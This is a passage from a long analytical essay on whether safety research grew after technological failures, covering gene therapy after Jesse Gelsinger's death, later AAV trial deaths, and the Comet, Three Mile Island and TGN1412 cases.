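Samulski also stayed in the field, but he hid what he was doing. In the mid-2000s he avoided the words "gene therapy" and told people he worked on "biological nanoparticles", a term he tried to trademark. He told Science News that disguising his work had seemed the only way to continue it. Doudna recalls researchers keeping the label out of their grant applications too. NIH's revised method classifies projects by searching their text for particular words and phrases, so it could miss those researchers.

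Others did leave. Science News reports that some laboratories closed and others changed direction, though it gives no numbers. Guangping Gao, who was working at Penn when Gelsinger died, describes a "dark age" of five to ten years in which the field went from hype to no hope. Foundations set up by the parents of sick children kept some laboratories going. Samulski says those laboratories would otherwise have closed or gone "where money was being made".

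These are the memories of people who stayed and eventually succeeded, and they may well remember the bad years as lonelier than they were. Researchers who moved to another subject in 2001 and did well there rarely appear in histories of gene therapy. But much work continued, even at Penn. In 2005 Jean Bennett was restoring the sight of blind dogs there, and Katherine High was working on haemophilia at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Both were on the team that won FDA approval in 2017 for Luxturna, a gene therapy for inherited blindness.

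There seems to be no count of the students and junior researchers who left gene therapy or never joined it, which is a serious gap. Senior scientists such as Wilson and Samulski had permanent posts and reputations to draw on, while a doctoral student choosing a subject in 2000 could choose another one. Figures for grants and trials would not include that student, and the loss might not affect the field for ten years. Records of doctoral theses and training grants could provide an estimate.

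### Did those who stayed do more safety work?

The accounting identity requires a field's total resources and the share of them spent on safety. For gene therapy, only partial figures exist for the total, and none for the share. NIH's spending on the field fell from $410 million in 2003 to $325 million in 2007. If 10% of it had gone to safety research in 2003, that share would have had to reach 12.6% by 2007 to keep the dollar amount the same, or about 14.8% to keep up with inflation. The field could easily have made such modest increases after a death and several leukaemias, but nobody recorded whether it did.

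The limited evidence is mixed. Clinical trials received about 9.5% of NIH's gene therapy money in both 2003 and 2007, so there was no general shift from clinical to laboratory research in those years. But companies had cut back more than universities, so academics did a larger share of the remaining research. Kapoor and Klueter suggest that academics are more likely to want to know why a setback happened. If so, the share of research devoted to safety would have risen even if no scientist had changed subject.

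Researchers' choice of vectors changed less than one might expect. By January 2004 they had used adenovirus in 240 trials, or 26% of the total. By the end of 2015 they had used it in 517, including about 20% of the trials added in between. Adeno-associated viruses, the kind that Wilson was collecting, rose from 19 trials to 155, or about 10% of the additions. The death doesn't fully explain this shift, because interest in these viruses began earlier. Samulski had found by 1994 that they could keep a gene working for an animal's whole life, and other laboratories were asking him for them from 1996. Researchers wanted them both because they worked better and because they seemed safer, so it's unclear how much of this research to count as safety work.

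Safety research also depends on the rest of its field. After the leukaemias, Maria Grazia Roncarolo's team in Milan, which was testing a different treatment for SCID, could enrol only one patient at a time. That limited how many people a hidden danger could harm, but the team needed eight years to treat its first 14 patients. In 2009 it published results showing that a retrovirus could treat the disease without causing leukaemia, which a faster trial might have shown years earlier.

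## Did gene therapy's new safety practices address what had gone wrong?

Regulators responded to Gelsinger's death mostly with rules about how researchers run and report trials, which addressed several of the organisational causes. The technical causes took much longer. Scientists redesigned the vector that had caused leukaemias, removing the feature responsible. They also moved from adenovirus to a milder virus, which for a time seemed to remove the danger that had killed Gelsinger. But patients died after researchers began giving the milder virus at doses hundreds of times higher than his.

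### The rules of 2000

In March 2000 the FDA announced that the sponsor of a gene therapy trial, the person or organisation legally responsible for it, would have to submit a plan for monitoring it. Monitors check that staff follow the protocol, protect participants' rights and report harm fully. According to the FDA's parent department, HHS (2000), the FDA would review the plans, ask for changes and inspect trials to check that sponsors followed them.

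A competent monitor would have compared Gelsinger's ammonia level with the limit in the protocol and noticed that the team had continued the trial past its own stopping rule. But sponsors choose the monitors, who report to them, and at Penn the sponsor was Wilson's institute. HHS acknowledged that investigators in some trials also belonged to the sponsoring organisation, but said only that NIH would work on procedures for more independent oversight.

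Part of the reporting problem was poor communication between agencies. Researchers had sent NIH very few of their serious adverse event reports on time. But in Senate testimony that May, Raub (2000), a science official at HHS, said a joint analysis had found that researchers reported such events to the FDA properly and promptly. FDA staff therefore began passing the reports on to NIH. This was a simple and sensible fix, but it would have made little difference to Gelsinger. The most important reports in his trial had reached the FDA late, and the FDA had then let the trial continue.

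HHS also planned to tell investigators to get participants' written consent again after any significant event that affected their safety. Raub's examples were an unexpected death or serious illness in the same trial, or in another trial using similar techniques. Penn's consent form hadn't mentioned that monkeys had fallen ill, and it's unclear whether those illnesses would have counted as such an event. Institutions would have to audit their consent records. For especially risky trials, HHS expected ethics boards to consider steps such as watching staff explain the trial to participants.

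The measures on financial interests were weaker. NIH promised guidance on its existing disclosure rules, and HHS planned public discussions about what participants should be told. Penn's consent form had already disclosed that Wilson and the university stood to gain, so a rule requiring only disclosure would have changed little in the form, except perhaps to add the amounts.

The HHS inspector general had found many ethics boards overworked and short of authority, and several of the new measures gave them more to do. NIH did reduce their work in one way. It let boards wait to review a project until it had passed the first stage of grant review, since NIH funded fewer than half of all applications. The administration also asked Congress to let the FDA fine researchers up to $250,000, and institutions up to $1 million, for repeated violations.

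These rules did not account for Gelsinger's death, which still puzzled members of NIH's advisory committee, Seachrist reported in BioWorld. One member, Breakefield, had read volumes of data and wanted to know whether the empty virus itself was toxic. The FDA and NIH set up safety symposia, planned for about four times a year, where researchers would share their data. The first, in March 2000, dealt with adenovirus vectors with more of the viral genes removed. Breakefield's question was important here because removing genes would not help if the virus's shell was the problem.

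The symposia came closer to safety research than any other reform. But none of the measures that Raub described limited how quickly a trial could raise its dose, or changed how the FDA decided whether to allow the next dose. The speed of the dose increases and the way the FDA decided whether to allow them were two of the more important causes of the death.

### Did the rules work?

The new inspections soon found similar failings elsewhere. At St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston, the FDA cited a gene therapy researcher for enrolling ineligible patients and departing from the protocol. Researchers at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine had given about 20 children a vector made from a viral stock that nobody had properly tested for HIV or hepatitis C. Early tests suggested that the stock contained both viruses, but the FDA's tests found neither. The FDA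 also asked sponsors across the country about their manufacturing and testing. Coghill reported in BioWorld that the agency had sent 156 letters covering 276 applications to run trials.

These cases suggest that the rules were aimed at a real and fairly widespread problem. There seems to be no count of protocol violations before and after 2000, so it is harder to say whether researchers behaved better afterwards. On the tenth anniversary of Gelsinger's death, Obasogie (2009) argued in *Ten Years Later* that the questionable practices behind it had become more troublesome. Protections for trial participants, he wrote, "seem to be waning at the very moment they are needed most". In 2019 NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials and requiring separate safety reports for them. This removed some duplication with the FDA's reviews, but it also ended the second check that officials had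 worked to strengthen in 2000.

### Why researchers turned to AAV

In 1965, scientists found adeno-associated virus (AAV), which cannot multiply by itself, as a contaminant in adenovirus cultures. Jude Samulski came across it in a virology book that listed it as causing no human disease, and he told Science News that this was "a eureka moment". An AAV vector keeps only the short sequences at each end of the virus's DNA, with the therapeutic gene between them.

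The switch to AAV addressed the first technical cause of Gelsinger's death, because AAV generally provokes a milder immune reaction than adenovirus. It also brought a new difficulty, because a first dose usually leaves the patient with antibodies that would block a second, according to *又一例基因治疗患儿死亡背后* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Doctors therefore can't start with a low dose and add more later. If the dose is too low to work, the patient may lose the only chance of treatment, so researchers have a reason to start high.

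Wilson's laboratory found its new types of AAV by searching monkey and human tissue for the virus's DNA. The researchers then copied the genes for each virus's shell and built vectors from them. The shell largely determines which cells a vector enters, so a new shell could reach organs that earlier vectors had reached poorly. Two of the new types, AAV8 and AAV9, became common in trials. Another, AAVhu68, came from a human sample and differs from AAV9 by only two amino acids.

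### How the leukaemias arose and how scientists reduced the risk

The leukaemias were unrelated to Gelsinger's immune reaction. They occurred in boys with SCID-X1, a form of SCID in which a faulty gene prevents immune cells from developing. Doctors took blood-forming cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add a working copy of the gene and returned the cells to his body. A retrovirus inserts its DNA into a cell's chromosomes, so all the cell's descendants inherit the new gene, but researchers could not control where in the chromosomes the DNA went.

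The ends of the vector's DNA contained enhancers, sequences that make nearby genes more active. The designers had relied on them to drive the therapeutic gene. In four of the five leukaemias, according to *LMO2 at 25 years*, the vector had landed in or just beside LMO2, a gene that promotes growth, and had switched it on. In the fifth, it had landed near another growth gene, CCND2.

The insertion was only the first step towards leukaemia. A cell with an overactive growth gene multiplied faster than its neighbours, and its descendants acquired further mutations. *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* lists three other genetic changes in the British patient's leukaemia, including the loss of a gene that suppresses tumours. This helps explain why the leukaemias took two to five and a half years to appear, and why a short trial could have missed them.

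Scientists responded by building a "self-inactivating" vector, deleting the viral enhancers and using a human promoter, or on-switch, that had caused fewer cancer-related changes in laboratory tests. In *A Modified γ-Retrovirus Vector for X-Linked Severe Combined Immunodeficiency*, Hacein-Bey-Abina, Pai and Gaspar (2014) reported results for nine boys treated in Paris and three American cities. One boy died of an adenovirus infection he had before treatment. Seven of the other eight developed working T cells, the immune cells they had lacked, about as quickly as boys in the earlier trials. Two of the seven received a second infusion, one about a month after the first and the other at 17.5 months. The eighth boy had a cord-blood transplant.

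None of the boys had developed leukaemia after a median of 33 months, but this was only weak evidence that the new vector was safer. In the earlier trials, the old vector had caused leukaemia in 25% of patients, half of them within 33 months. If the new vector were just as dangerous, each boy would have had about a one-in-eight chance of developing leukaemia by that point. The chance of seeing no cases among the seven boys who kept their corrected cells would then have been about 0.875⁷, or 39%.

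Better evidence came from the boys' blood. Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues mapped about 29,000 places where the new vector had inserted itself and compared them with about 13,000 from the earlier trials. The overall pattern was similar, so the new vector was not avoiding dangerous parts of the chromosomes. But far fewer of the surviving cells had insertions near LMO2, CCND2 and other genes linked to cancer. Most likely, the vector still sometimes landed beside these genes but no longer switched them on, so the affected cells did not outgrow the rest. The researchers called the safety result preliminary.

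The danger also depends on the disease. In 2009, Roncarolo's team in Milan reported no leukaemia in patients with a different form of SCID, whom it had treated using an older type of retrovirus. However, *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* reports that, more than 20 years after the first treatments, one patient given that therapy had developed leukaemia from an insertion at LMO2. That is still a much lower rate than in SCID-X1, and the doctors judged that the treatment's benefits outweighed its risks. But the early results from Milan could not have ruled out a rare cancer that took many years to develop.

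### The warning of 2018

Treatments that target the liver typically need 10¹² to 10¹³ copies of the AAV vector's DNA per kilogram of body weight. Blood vessels in muscle and the nervous system are less porous than those in the liver, so treatments for these tissues need 10 to 100 times as much. A dose of 2 × 10¹⁴ is more than 300 times the number of particles per kilogram that Gelsinger received. The comparison is rough because the viruses differ and laboratories measure doses differently. When 16 laboratories measured the same AAV standard, their results varied a hundredfold.

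Wilson's laboratory gave the clearest early warning about these doses. *Severe Toxicity in Nonhuman Primates and Piglets Following High-Dose Intravenous Administration* (Hinderer, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which three young monkeys and three piglets received 2 × 10¹⁴ copies per kilogram of an AAVhu68 vector. The vector carried a gene for treating spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. DNA Science's *A Hiccup in Gene Therapy Progress?* reports that in a trial for the disease, nine of the 12 children in one group had received the same dose of a slightly different vector.

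On the fourth morning, staff found one monkey barely responsive. It went into shock within three hours, and the researchers put it down. About 95% of its liver was dead or degenerating, and it had signs of the same clotting disorder Wilson's team had seen in monkeys in 1998. Its level of interleukin-6, which had also surged in Gelsinger, had risen from 0.2 to 6,490 picograms per millilitre. The other two monkeys had abnormal liver tests but recovered. The piglets' livers were unharmed, but within two weeks all three had trouble walking because of damage to sensory nerve cells, and the researchers put them down too.

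Hinderer and colleagues compared the timing and features of the monkey's illness to the fatal reaction to adenovirus. They also found that a modest increase in dose could make the outcome much worse and that animals given the same dose could react very differently. Both points had come up at the NIH meeting after Gelsinger's death. But the researchers thought the resemblance was incomplete, because they suspected that high doses of AAV also injured liver cells directly. A later monkey study, *Biodistribution and Tolerability of AAV-PHP.B-CBh-SMN1 in Wistar Han Rats and Cynomolgus Macaques*, supports this suspicion. One monkey died, and the damaged livers contained no invading inflammatory cells.

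Six animals could not show how often people would suffer the same harm. *Safety first*, a commentary on the work, warned against confusing the severe reactions in a few animals with the mild, temporary changes in blood tests that doctors saw in trials. The children with spinal muscular atrophy had done remarkably well. The type of vector also mattered. In a second experiment, Wilson's group put down a monkey that had received a modified AAV9 at 7.5 × 10¹³ copies per kilogram, while another given ordinary AAV9 at the same dose survived. BioCentury's *Wilson reports fatal primate toxicity with second AAV9 variant* reasonably concluded that the dangerous dose varies widely between products.

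BioCentury's *Wilson discloses fatal animal liver, neuron toxicities with AAVs* (2018) reports that Wilson had also resigned from the scientific advisory board of Solid Biosciences, a company developing a high-dose treatment, over "emerging" concerns about such doses. In March 2018 the FDA halted Solid's trial after a patient had a serious reaction. Terence Flotte, editor of the journal that published the animal study, urged researchers to share safety data, saying it was "not a time to protect proprietary interests or academic rivalries" (Medical Xpress, *New study shows severe toxicity with high-dose AAV9-based gene therapy*, 2018).

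Doctors did learn to treat some of the reactions. In 2018 and 2019, several high-dose trials paused after patients developed low platelet counts, kidney damage and activation of complement, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes. *Gene Therapy for Neuronopathic Mucopolysaccharidoses* reports that patients recovered completely after treatment with steroids and, in severe cases, a drug that blocks complement. This was useful safety work, but it may also have made high doses seem more manageable than they were.

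### The Audentes deaths

Audentes Therapeutics was testing an AAV8 vector in boys with X-linked myotubular myopathy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles. Without intervention, more than half of affected boys die in their first 18 months. The trial enrolled 24 boys who depended on ventilators and gave them between 1.3 and 3 × 10¹⁴ copies of the vector per kilogram of body weight. In 2020 three boys who had received the highest dose died after progressive liver damage, and a fourth boy died later. *Delivery of Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors to the Central Nervous System* reports that all four had severe cholestatic liver injury, in which bile cannot drain properly from the liver.

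In tests for this trial, infant monkeys had received 8 × 10¹⁴ copies per kilogram with no abnormal liver tests or clotting problems. Hinderer and colleagues cited these tests as an example of how monkeys could help researchers choose a dose. Yet boys in the trial died after receiving less than half as much. The team that treated Gelsinger had also relied on monkeys that survived the dose that killed him. The monkeys in both cases were healthy, and the patients' diseases may have made them more vulnerable.

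The deaths otherwise looked quite different from Gelsinger's. His immune system reacted within a day, and several organs failed at once. The boys' illness developed more slowly and centred on the liver. One suspected cause is T cells attacking liver cells that contain pieces of the viral shell. A different part of the immune response probably killed Gelsinger. Researchers have not established exactly how the vector contributed to the boys' deaths.

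### The deaths after Sarepta's treatment

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is an approved AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that progressively destroys boys' muscles. In March 2025 the company reported that a teenage boy had died after receiving it, and a second boy died within months. Both boys could no longer walk. They needed hospital care within two months of the infusion and died of acute liver failure. Particle.news' *FDA Adds Boxed Liver Warning and Limits Elevidys to Ambulatory Boys* mentions a third death after treatment, but the FDA based its warning on these two.

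Sarepta stopped supplying the treatment for boys who could not walk. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Therapeutics Announces Update on ELEVIDYS Label, Company Restructuring* (2025) reports that a panel of specialists also proposed giving them sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The FDA announced an investigation in June and, according to Particle.news' *FDA Adds Boxed Warning to Elevidys*, halted shipments in July during its review. In November it added its strongest warning to the label and restricted the treatment to patients aged four or over who could still walk. The agency also advised weekly liver tests for at least three months and ordered a study to follow about 200 patients for at least a year each.

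The response was better than the one at Penn in an important respect, because regulators investigated a known pattern of harm and told the public what they found. Weekly tests should also help doctors catch liver damage before it becomes fatal. But the tests and the restriction don't show why the two boys' livers failed. The 200-patient study may not show how common such deaths are either. Even if no patients died, the true risk of death could be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical standard.

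### How much do the later deaths resemble Gelsinger's?

The death most like Gelsinger's is that of a boy in a Chinese trial of HG302, a gene-editing treatment for Duchenne that uses AAV. He was the last of four participants and the only one who received a high dose. HuidaGene, the developer, says severe activation of complement and cytokines (immune signalling proteins) led to acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which fluid fills the lungs. The other three boys, who received lower doses, had no comparable reaction. Gelsinger was also his trial's last participant, received its highest dose and had a surge of cytokines before his lungs failed.

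A girl under four who was treated in the United States in September 2025 also died quickly, about 65 hours after the infusion, but for a different reason. Her treatment used an AAV shell that Capsida Biotherapeutics had altered to attach to blood vessels in the brain and cross into brain tissue. 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026) summarises a medical case report published this month, which describes leaking blood vessels and swelling of the brain, without the severe liver damage of earlier cases. The modified shell may have been responsible, but investigators have not found what triggered the damage.

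The original animal tests had used about twice the girl's dose, and the monkeys looked normal when researchers examined them months later. After her death, researchers gave monkeys a higher dose, changed the preventive drugs and examined the animals' brains after three days. They found swelling, and one monkey died. Because they had changed several things at once, they cannot tell which change exposed the danger. The earlier examination may have come too late to catch a temporary injury. Capsida closed the trial and a planned Parkinson's trial that used the same shell.

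Some deaths have also been disclosed late. HuidaGene says the hospital reported the boy's death to its ethics board on time, but the public learned of it only about a year later, when the news outlet STAT reported it in August 2026. Another child, a six-year-old girl, died in March 2025, seven days after researchers in Shanghai put a high dose of AAV into the fluid around her brain and spinal cord. 虎嗅网's *自闭症基因治疗，距离真正能用还有多远？* (2026) attributes her death to a severe immune reaction to the treatment. According to 虎嗅网's *基因治疗，与18岁少年之死* (2026), the researchers concealed her death, and her family exposed it after the researchers had published a paper on the work. American reporting rules could not have prevented these delays, but the delays kept researchers elsewhere from learning promptly from both deaths.

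Cancer has also become a concern again. In August 2026 the FDA halted a trial of a treatment for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disease, after doctors found masses on the spines of five patients (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026) describes tumours in patients who had received an approved AAV9 treatment for spinal muscular atrophy. These reports alone don't show that the vectors caused the growths. Investigators will need to check whether vector DNA inserted itself beside a growth gene, as it did in the leukaemias.

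Most of the later deaths, like Gelsinger's, involved a large dose of virus and a harmful reaction that earlier animal tests had not predicted, but they did not all have the same mechanism. The table lists the main causes of harm in gene therapy and the responses to them.

| Cause | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immune reaction to adenovirus | Researchers moved to AAV | Generally milder reactions, but deaths at high doses |
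| Toxicity that rose steeply with dose | Wilson suggested smaller dose steps; the main reforms of 2000 set no limit | Wilson's group saw the same steep rise with AAV in 2018 |
| Animal tests that missed the danger | Wilson's group urged careful monkey tests and early monitoring | Boys died at less than half the dose that infant monkeys had tolerated |
| Team passed its stopping rule and treated an ineligible participant | FDA reviewed monitoring plans and inspected more trials | Inspectors found similar failings elsewhere; no good count of later violations |
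| FDA allowed the highest dose despite reports of severe reactions | No direct change among the main reforms | Unknown |
| Late reports of harm to NIH | FDA began sharing its reports with NIH | NIH ended its separate reporting system in 2019 |
| Consent form omitted known risks | New consent required after significant events | Unclear whether harm to animals would count |
| Researchers' financial interests | More guidance on disclosure | Researchers could still hold a stake in what they tested |
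| Retrovirus switched on a growth gene | Scientists removed the viral enhancers | No leukaemia in the 2014 trial, and far fewer insertions near cancer genes among surviving cells |

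## What happened to safety research after failures in other technologies?

Nobody has fully explained why Gelsinger died, but official investigators explained the failures of the Comet airliner, the Three Mile Island reactor, the experimental drug TGN1412 and Uber's self-driving car, each within two years. Most of the businesses responsible did badly afterwards, but other companies, including their rivals, used what the investigators had learned.

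### The Comet, 1954

After a Comet crashed off Elba in January 1954, a committee looked for possible causes, with members from De Havilland, the airline BOAC and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and its only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wings. De Havilland's engineers did not suspect the cabin, because a test section had survived about 18,000 pressurisations. A separate safety board told the minister that nobody had found the cause, but it saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions", and flights resumed.

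The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government research centre, joined the investigation after the second crash, near Naples in April. Its director, Arnold Hall, decided ten days after the crash to test a complete cabin. Tests began in early June, and the cabin burst on 24 June. The engineers had filled it with water, which hardly compresses, so that it would split without much violence. A cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the crack began.

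The engineers then glued strain gauges, which measure stretching, near the corners of the windows. De Havilland had calculated a stress there of 28,000 pounds per square inch, less than half the 65,000 that the alloy could bear. Farnborough's measurements implied about 43,000 at the edge of the metal. Both figures could be right, since De Havilland's was an average over two or three inches and Farnborough's was for a single point. But fatigue cracks start at the point of highest stress, so the average had made the windows seem safer than they were.

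The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft only 900, while the test cabin lasted 3,060 before it burst. The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cohen, accepted that cabins built to the same drawings could differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine, so the test result was compatible with fatigue in both aircraft. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, pointed out that the tank test by itself showed only that fatigue was possible. Fatigue became the most probable cause at Elba once investigators had eliminated the others.

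The Royal Navy recovered better evidence from the sea, raising about 70% of the Elba aircraft, including a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue beside a window for a radio aerial. Engineers at Farnborough also built wooden models of the Comet that would break where the cabin had probably failed. They launched the models from a balloon, and the pieces fell in a pattern that matched the wreckage. The Naples aircraft lay too deep to salvage, so the cause of that crash remains an inference.

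Cohen also examined why De Havilland's own fatigue test had misled the company. Harper, its chief structural engineer, had known that earlier high-pressure tests might lengthen the life of the test cabin, but judged that 16,000 further cycles left ample margin. The test cabin was also only a front section, closed off by a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which could have changed the stresses around them. Cohen blamed nobody, finding that De Havilland had followed what engineers then considered good practice.

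This may have made it easier for De Havilland to share what it knew. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* describes the company publishing the design lessons in its own magazine and discussing them with organisations abroad. The lessons therefore reached the manufacturers that were about to take De Havilland's market.

Public money paid for much of the later testing. In Hansard (1958), the official record of the British Parliament, a minister reported that the Ministry of Supply had bought 29 Comets, without engines, for slightly more than £9 million. Eight were for research, mostly fatigue tests on the ground. Frank Beswick, an opposition MP, called the idea that the ministry needed eight "quite ludicrous" and suspected that the purchase was meant to rescue the Comet's manufacturer. The minister denied buying more than the tests required.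 The purchases could have served both research and a rescue, so the £9 million is a poor measure of how much the government wanted to spend on safety research. The research also began before the crashes, as the ministry had already stepped up its work on fatigue in light alloys over the previous two or three years.

The effect on people is harder to trace. In Hansard (1955), an MP asked what would happen to BOAC's small team of Comet experts while the aircraft was out of service, and the minister replied that this was first a matter for the airline. The Air Registration Board planned to add eminent scientists to its council. Farnborough had previously advised only on fatigue in the Comet's wings, but now had detailed knowledge of the cabin.

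The new rules closely addressed the failure mechanism. By November 1954, before Cohen reported, the Air Registration Board had decided to require tank tests of complete cabins. It wanted at least two airframes of each prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests.

Designers also changed their approach. The Comet was a "safe-life" design: engineers estimated how long each critical part would last without significant cracking and planned to repair or replace it before then. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how the industry moved to "fail-safe" design in the late 1950s. A fail-safe structure must still carry its load after one part has cracked, long enough for an inspector to find the damage. The FAA gives the Boeing 707 as an early example. This approach addressed the Comet's failure better than a more accurate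 estimate of its life would have, because it allowed for the estimate being wrong.

The knowledge gained from the Comet had limits. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, but the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows that in tests its cracks began at rivet holes instead. American military designers seem to have learned little from the Comet at first. The US Air Force accepted its B-47 bomber after strength tests alone, then lost four to fatigue in March and April 1958. Wanhill and colleagues explain that civil regulators did not initially require full-scale tests of fail-safe designs, and later exempted some aircraft based on older types. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost part of its cabin skin to fatigue cracks.

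De Havilland's commercial decline was slow. BOAC ordered 19 of the redesigned Comet 4 (Hansard, 1955). An MP complained that the De Havilland group had just made record profits, and the minister replied that the group did much more than build aircraft (Hansard, 1956). The Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, but the Boeing 707 followed within weeks. De Havilland built 77 Comet 4s, while Douglas built 556 of its rival DC-8. The 707 and DC-8 were much larger than the Comet, so De Havilland might have lost most of the market even without the crashes.

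### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument led them to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted, although very little radiation escaped.

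President Carter appointed a 12-member commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* attributes the accident to human, institutional and mechanical failures. Equipment faults started the accident and helped hide the state of the reactor. The operators then turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but the commission found that poor training had left them unprepared.

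Others in the industry already had the information the operators needed. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had still not done so when the Pennsylvania reactor melted 13 months later.

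The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant about every two years and gives the plant a confidential grade. Company heads learn one another's grades at private meetings, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO also collects reports of faults from every plant and circulates the important ones, which nobody had done effectively after Davis-Besse.

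The utilities had a selfish reason to do this, because after Three Mile Island each knew that a serious accident at another company's badly run plant could force its own plants to shut down. Confidentiality made managers more willing to report mistakes, but it also kept the public from knowing which plants INPO considered poor.

The accident also changed the fortunes of probabilistic risk assessment, a method of estimating how often a chain of failures will lead to an accident. In its simplest form:

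*accidents per year = initiating faults per year × probability that each safeguard then fails*

Suppose a reactor's feedwater pumps fail twice a year, the relief valve sticks open one time in 100, and operators overlook the open valve one time in ten. These invented figures give 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 accidents a year, or one every 500 years. A country with 70 such reactors would have one about every seven years. The same calculation can also show where an improvement would help most. For example, if a misleading light raised the chance that operators overlook the valve from one in ten to one in two, accidents would be five times as common.

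A government study had already used the method in 1975. Led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. Critics showed that it had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a small leak and human error destroyed the core at Three Mile Island. The accident persuaded the NRC to return to this existing safety research, and in 1988 it asked every plant to search systematically for its own weak points.

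New money for safety came quickly. Within weeks the utilities' research institute set up a centre to analyse the accident, and plant owners spent heavily on new instruments, simulators and training. Government support was less durable. The NRC's research budget shrank during the 1980s, and in 1986 a committee of the National Research Council called for reviving the programme. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Most of that money did not go to research, though some paid for useful study of how a core melts.

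Reactor orders had begun to fall before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The decline reduced the supply of researchers, because students had less reason to study nuclear engineering and many American universities closed their programmes over the next two decades. Operating plants, however, needed more trained people after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required an adviser with engineering training on each shift, and operators practised emergencies on simulators that copied their own control rooms.

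These changes addressed the confusing instruments, the poor training and the failure to pass on warnings. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. This suggests that plants were running better, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that the official recommendations mostly rearranged organisation charts without changing the regulator's incentives. Kemeny's commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter did not make even that change. The criticism applies better to the regulator than to the utilities, which now had a financial reason to care about one another's grades.

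### The TGN1412 trial, 2006

TeGenero, a small German company, designed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. The antibody attached to CD28, a receptor on the surface of T cells, and activated the cells without the second signal they normally need. Staff at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London first gave it to people on 13 March 2006. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, with about ten minutes between doses.

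Each of the six men had a severe headache, pain or nausea within about 90 minutes of his infusion. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, as Gelsinger's immune system had, and by the next day all six were in intensive care with several organs failing. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The infusions were so close together that staff had given the drug to most or all of the men before they could see its effect on the first.

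Britain's medicines regulator checked how the drug was made and how the trial was run, and found no error that could explain the reaction. The government then asked a group of scientists under the pharmacologist Gordon Duff to find out why the trial had gone wrong. The group reported at the end of 2006 and made 22 recommendations.

TeGenero had relied on tests in cynomolgus monkeys, whose CD28 receptor closely resembles the human one. The researchers saw no harm in the monkeys at doses up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, which was a five-hundredth of that dose and lower than the usual rules required.

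The monkeys' CD28 receptor matched the human one, but it was not on all the same cells. In people, the memory T cells that respond fastest still have CD28, and they released most of the cytokines. British government scientists later found that the equivalent monkey cells lose the receptor as they mature, so the drug could not attach to them. Laboratory tests on human blood cells had also missed the danger, because the drug did little when it floated freely in the dish. When the scientists fixed it to a surface, which better imitated conditions in the body, the cells released large amounts of cytokines.

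Duff's group recommended a different way of choosing the first dose for high-risk drugs. Instead of starting from the highest dose that does no visible harm to animals, researchers estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. For a drug like TGN1412 they can do this from the share of receptors it will occupy:

*share occupied = C ÷ (C + K)*

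The fraction of receptors a drug occupies is C ÷ (C + K), where C is its concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. A 70-kilogram volunteer received 7 milligrams of TGN1412 in about 2.5 litres of plasma, or roughly 18.7 nanomoles per litre. K was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the first dose occupied about 18.7 ÷ 20.6, or 91%, of the receptors. A larger dose could have had little additional effect, even though this one had looked five hundred times smaller than necessary. To occupy only 10% of the receptors, researchers would have had to start at about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the men received.

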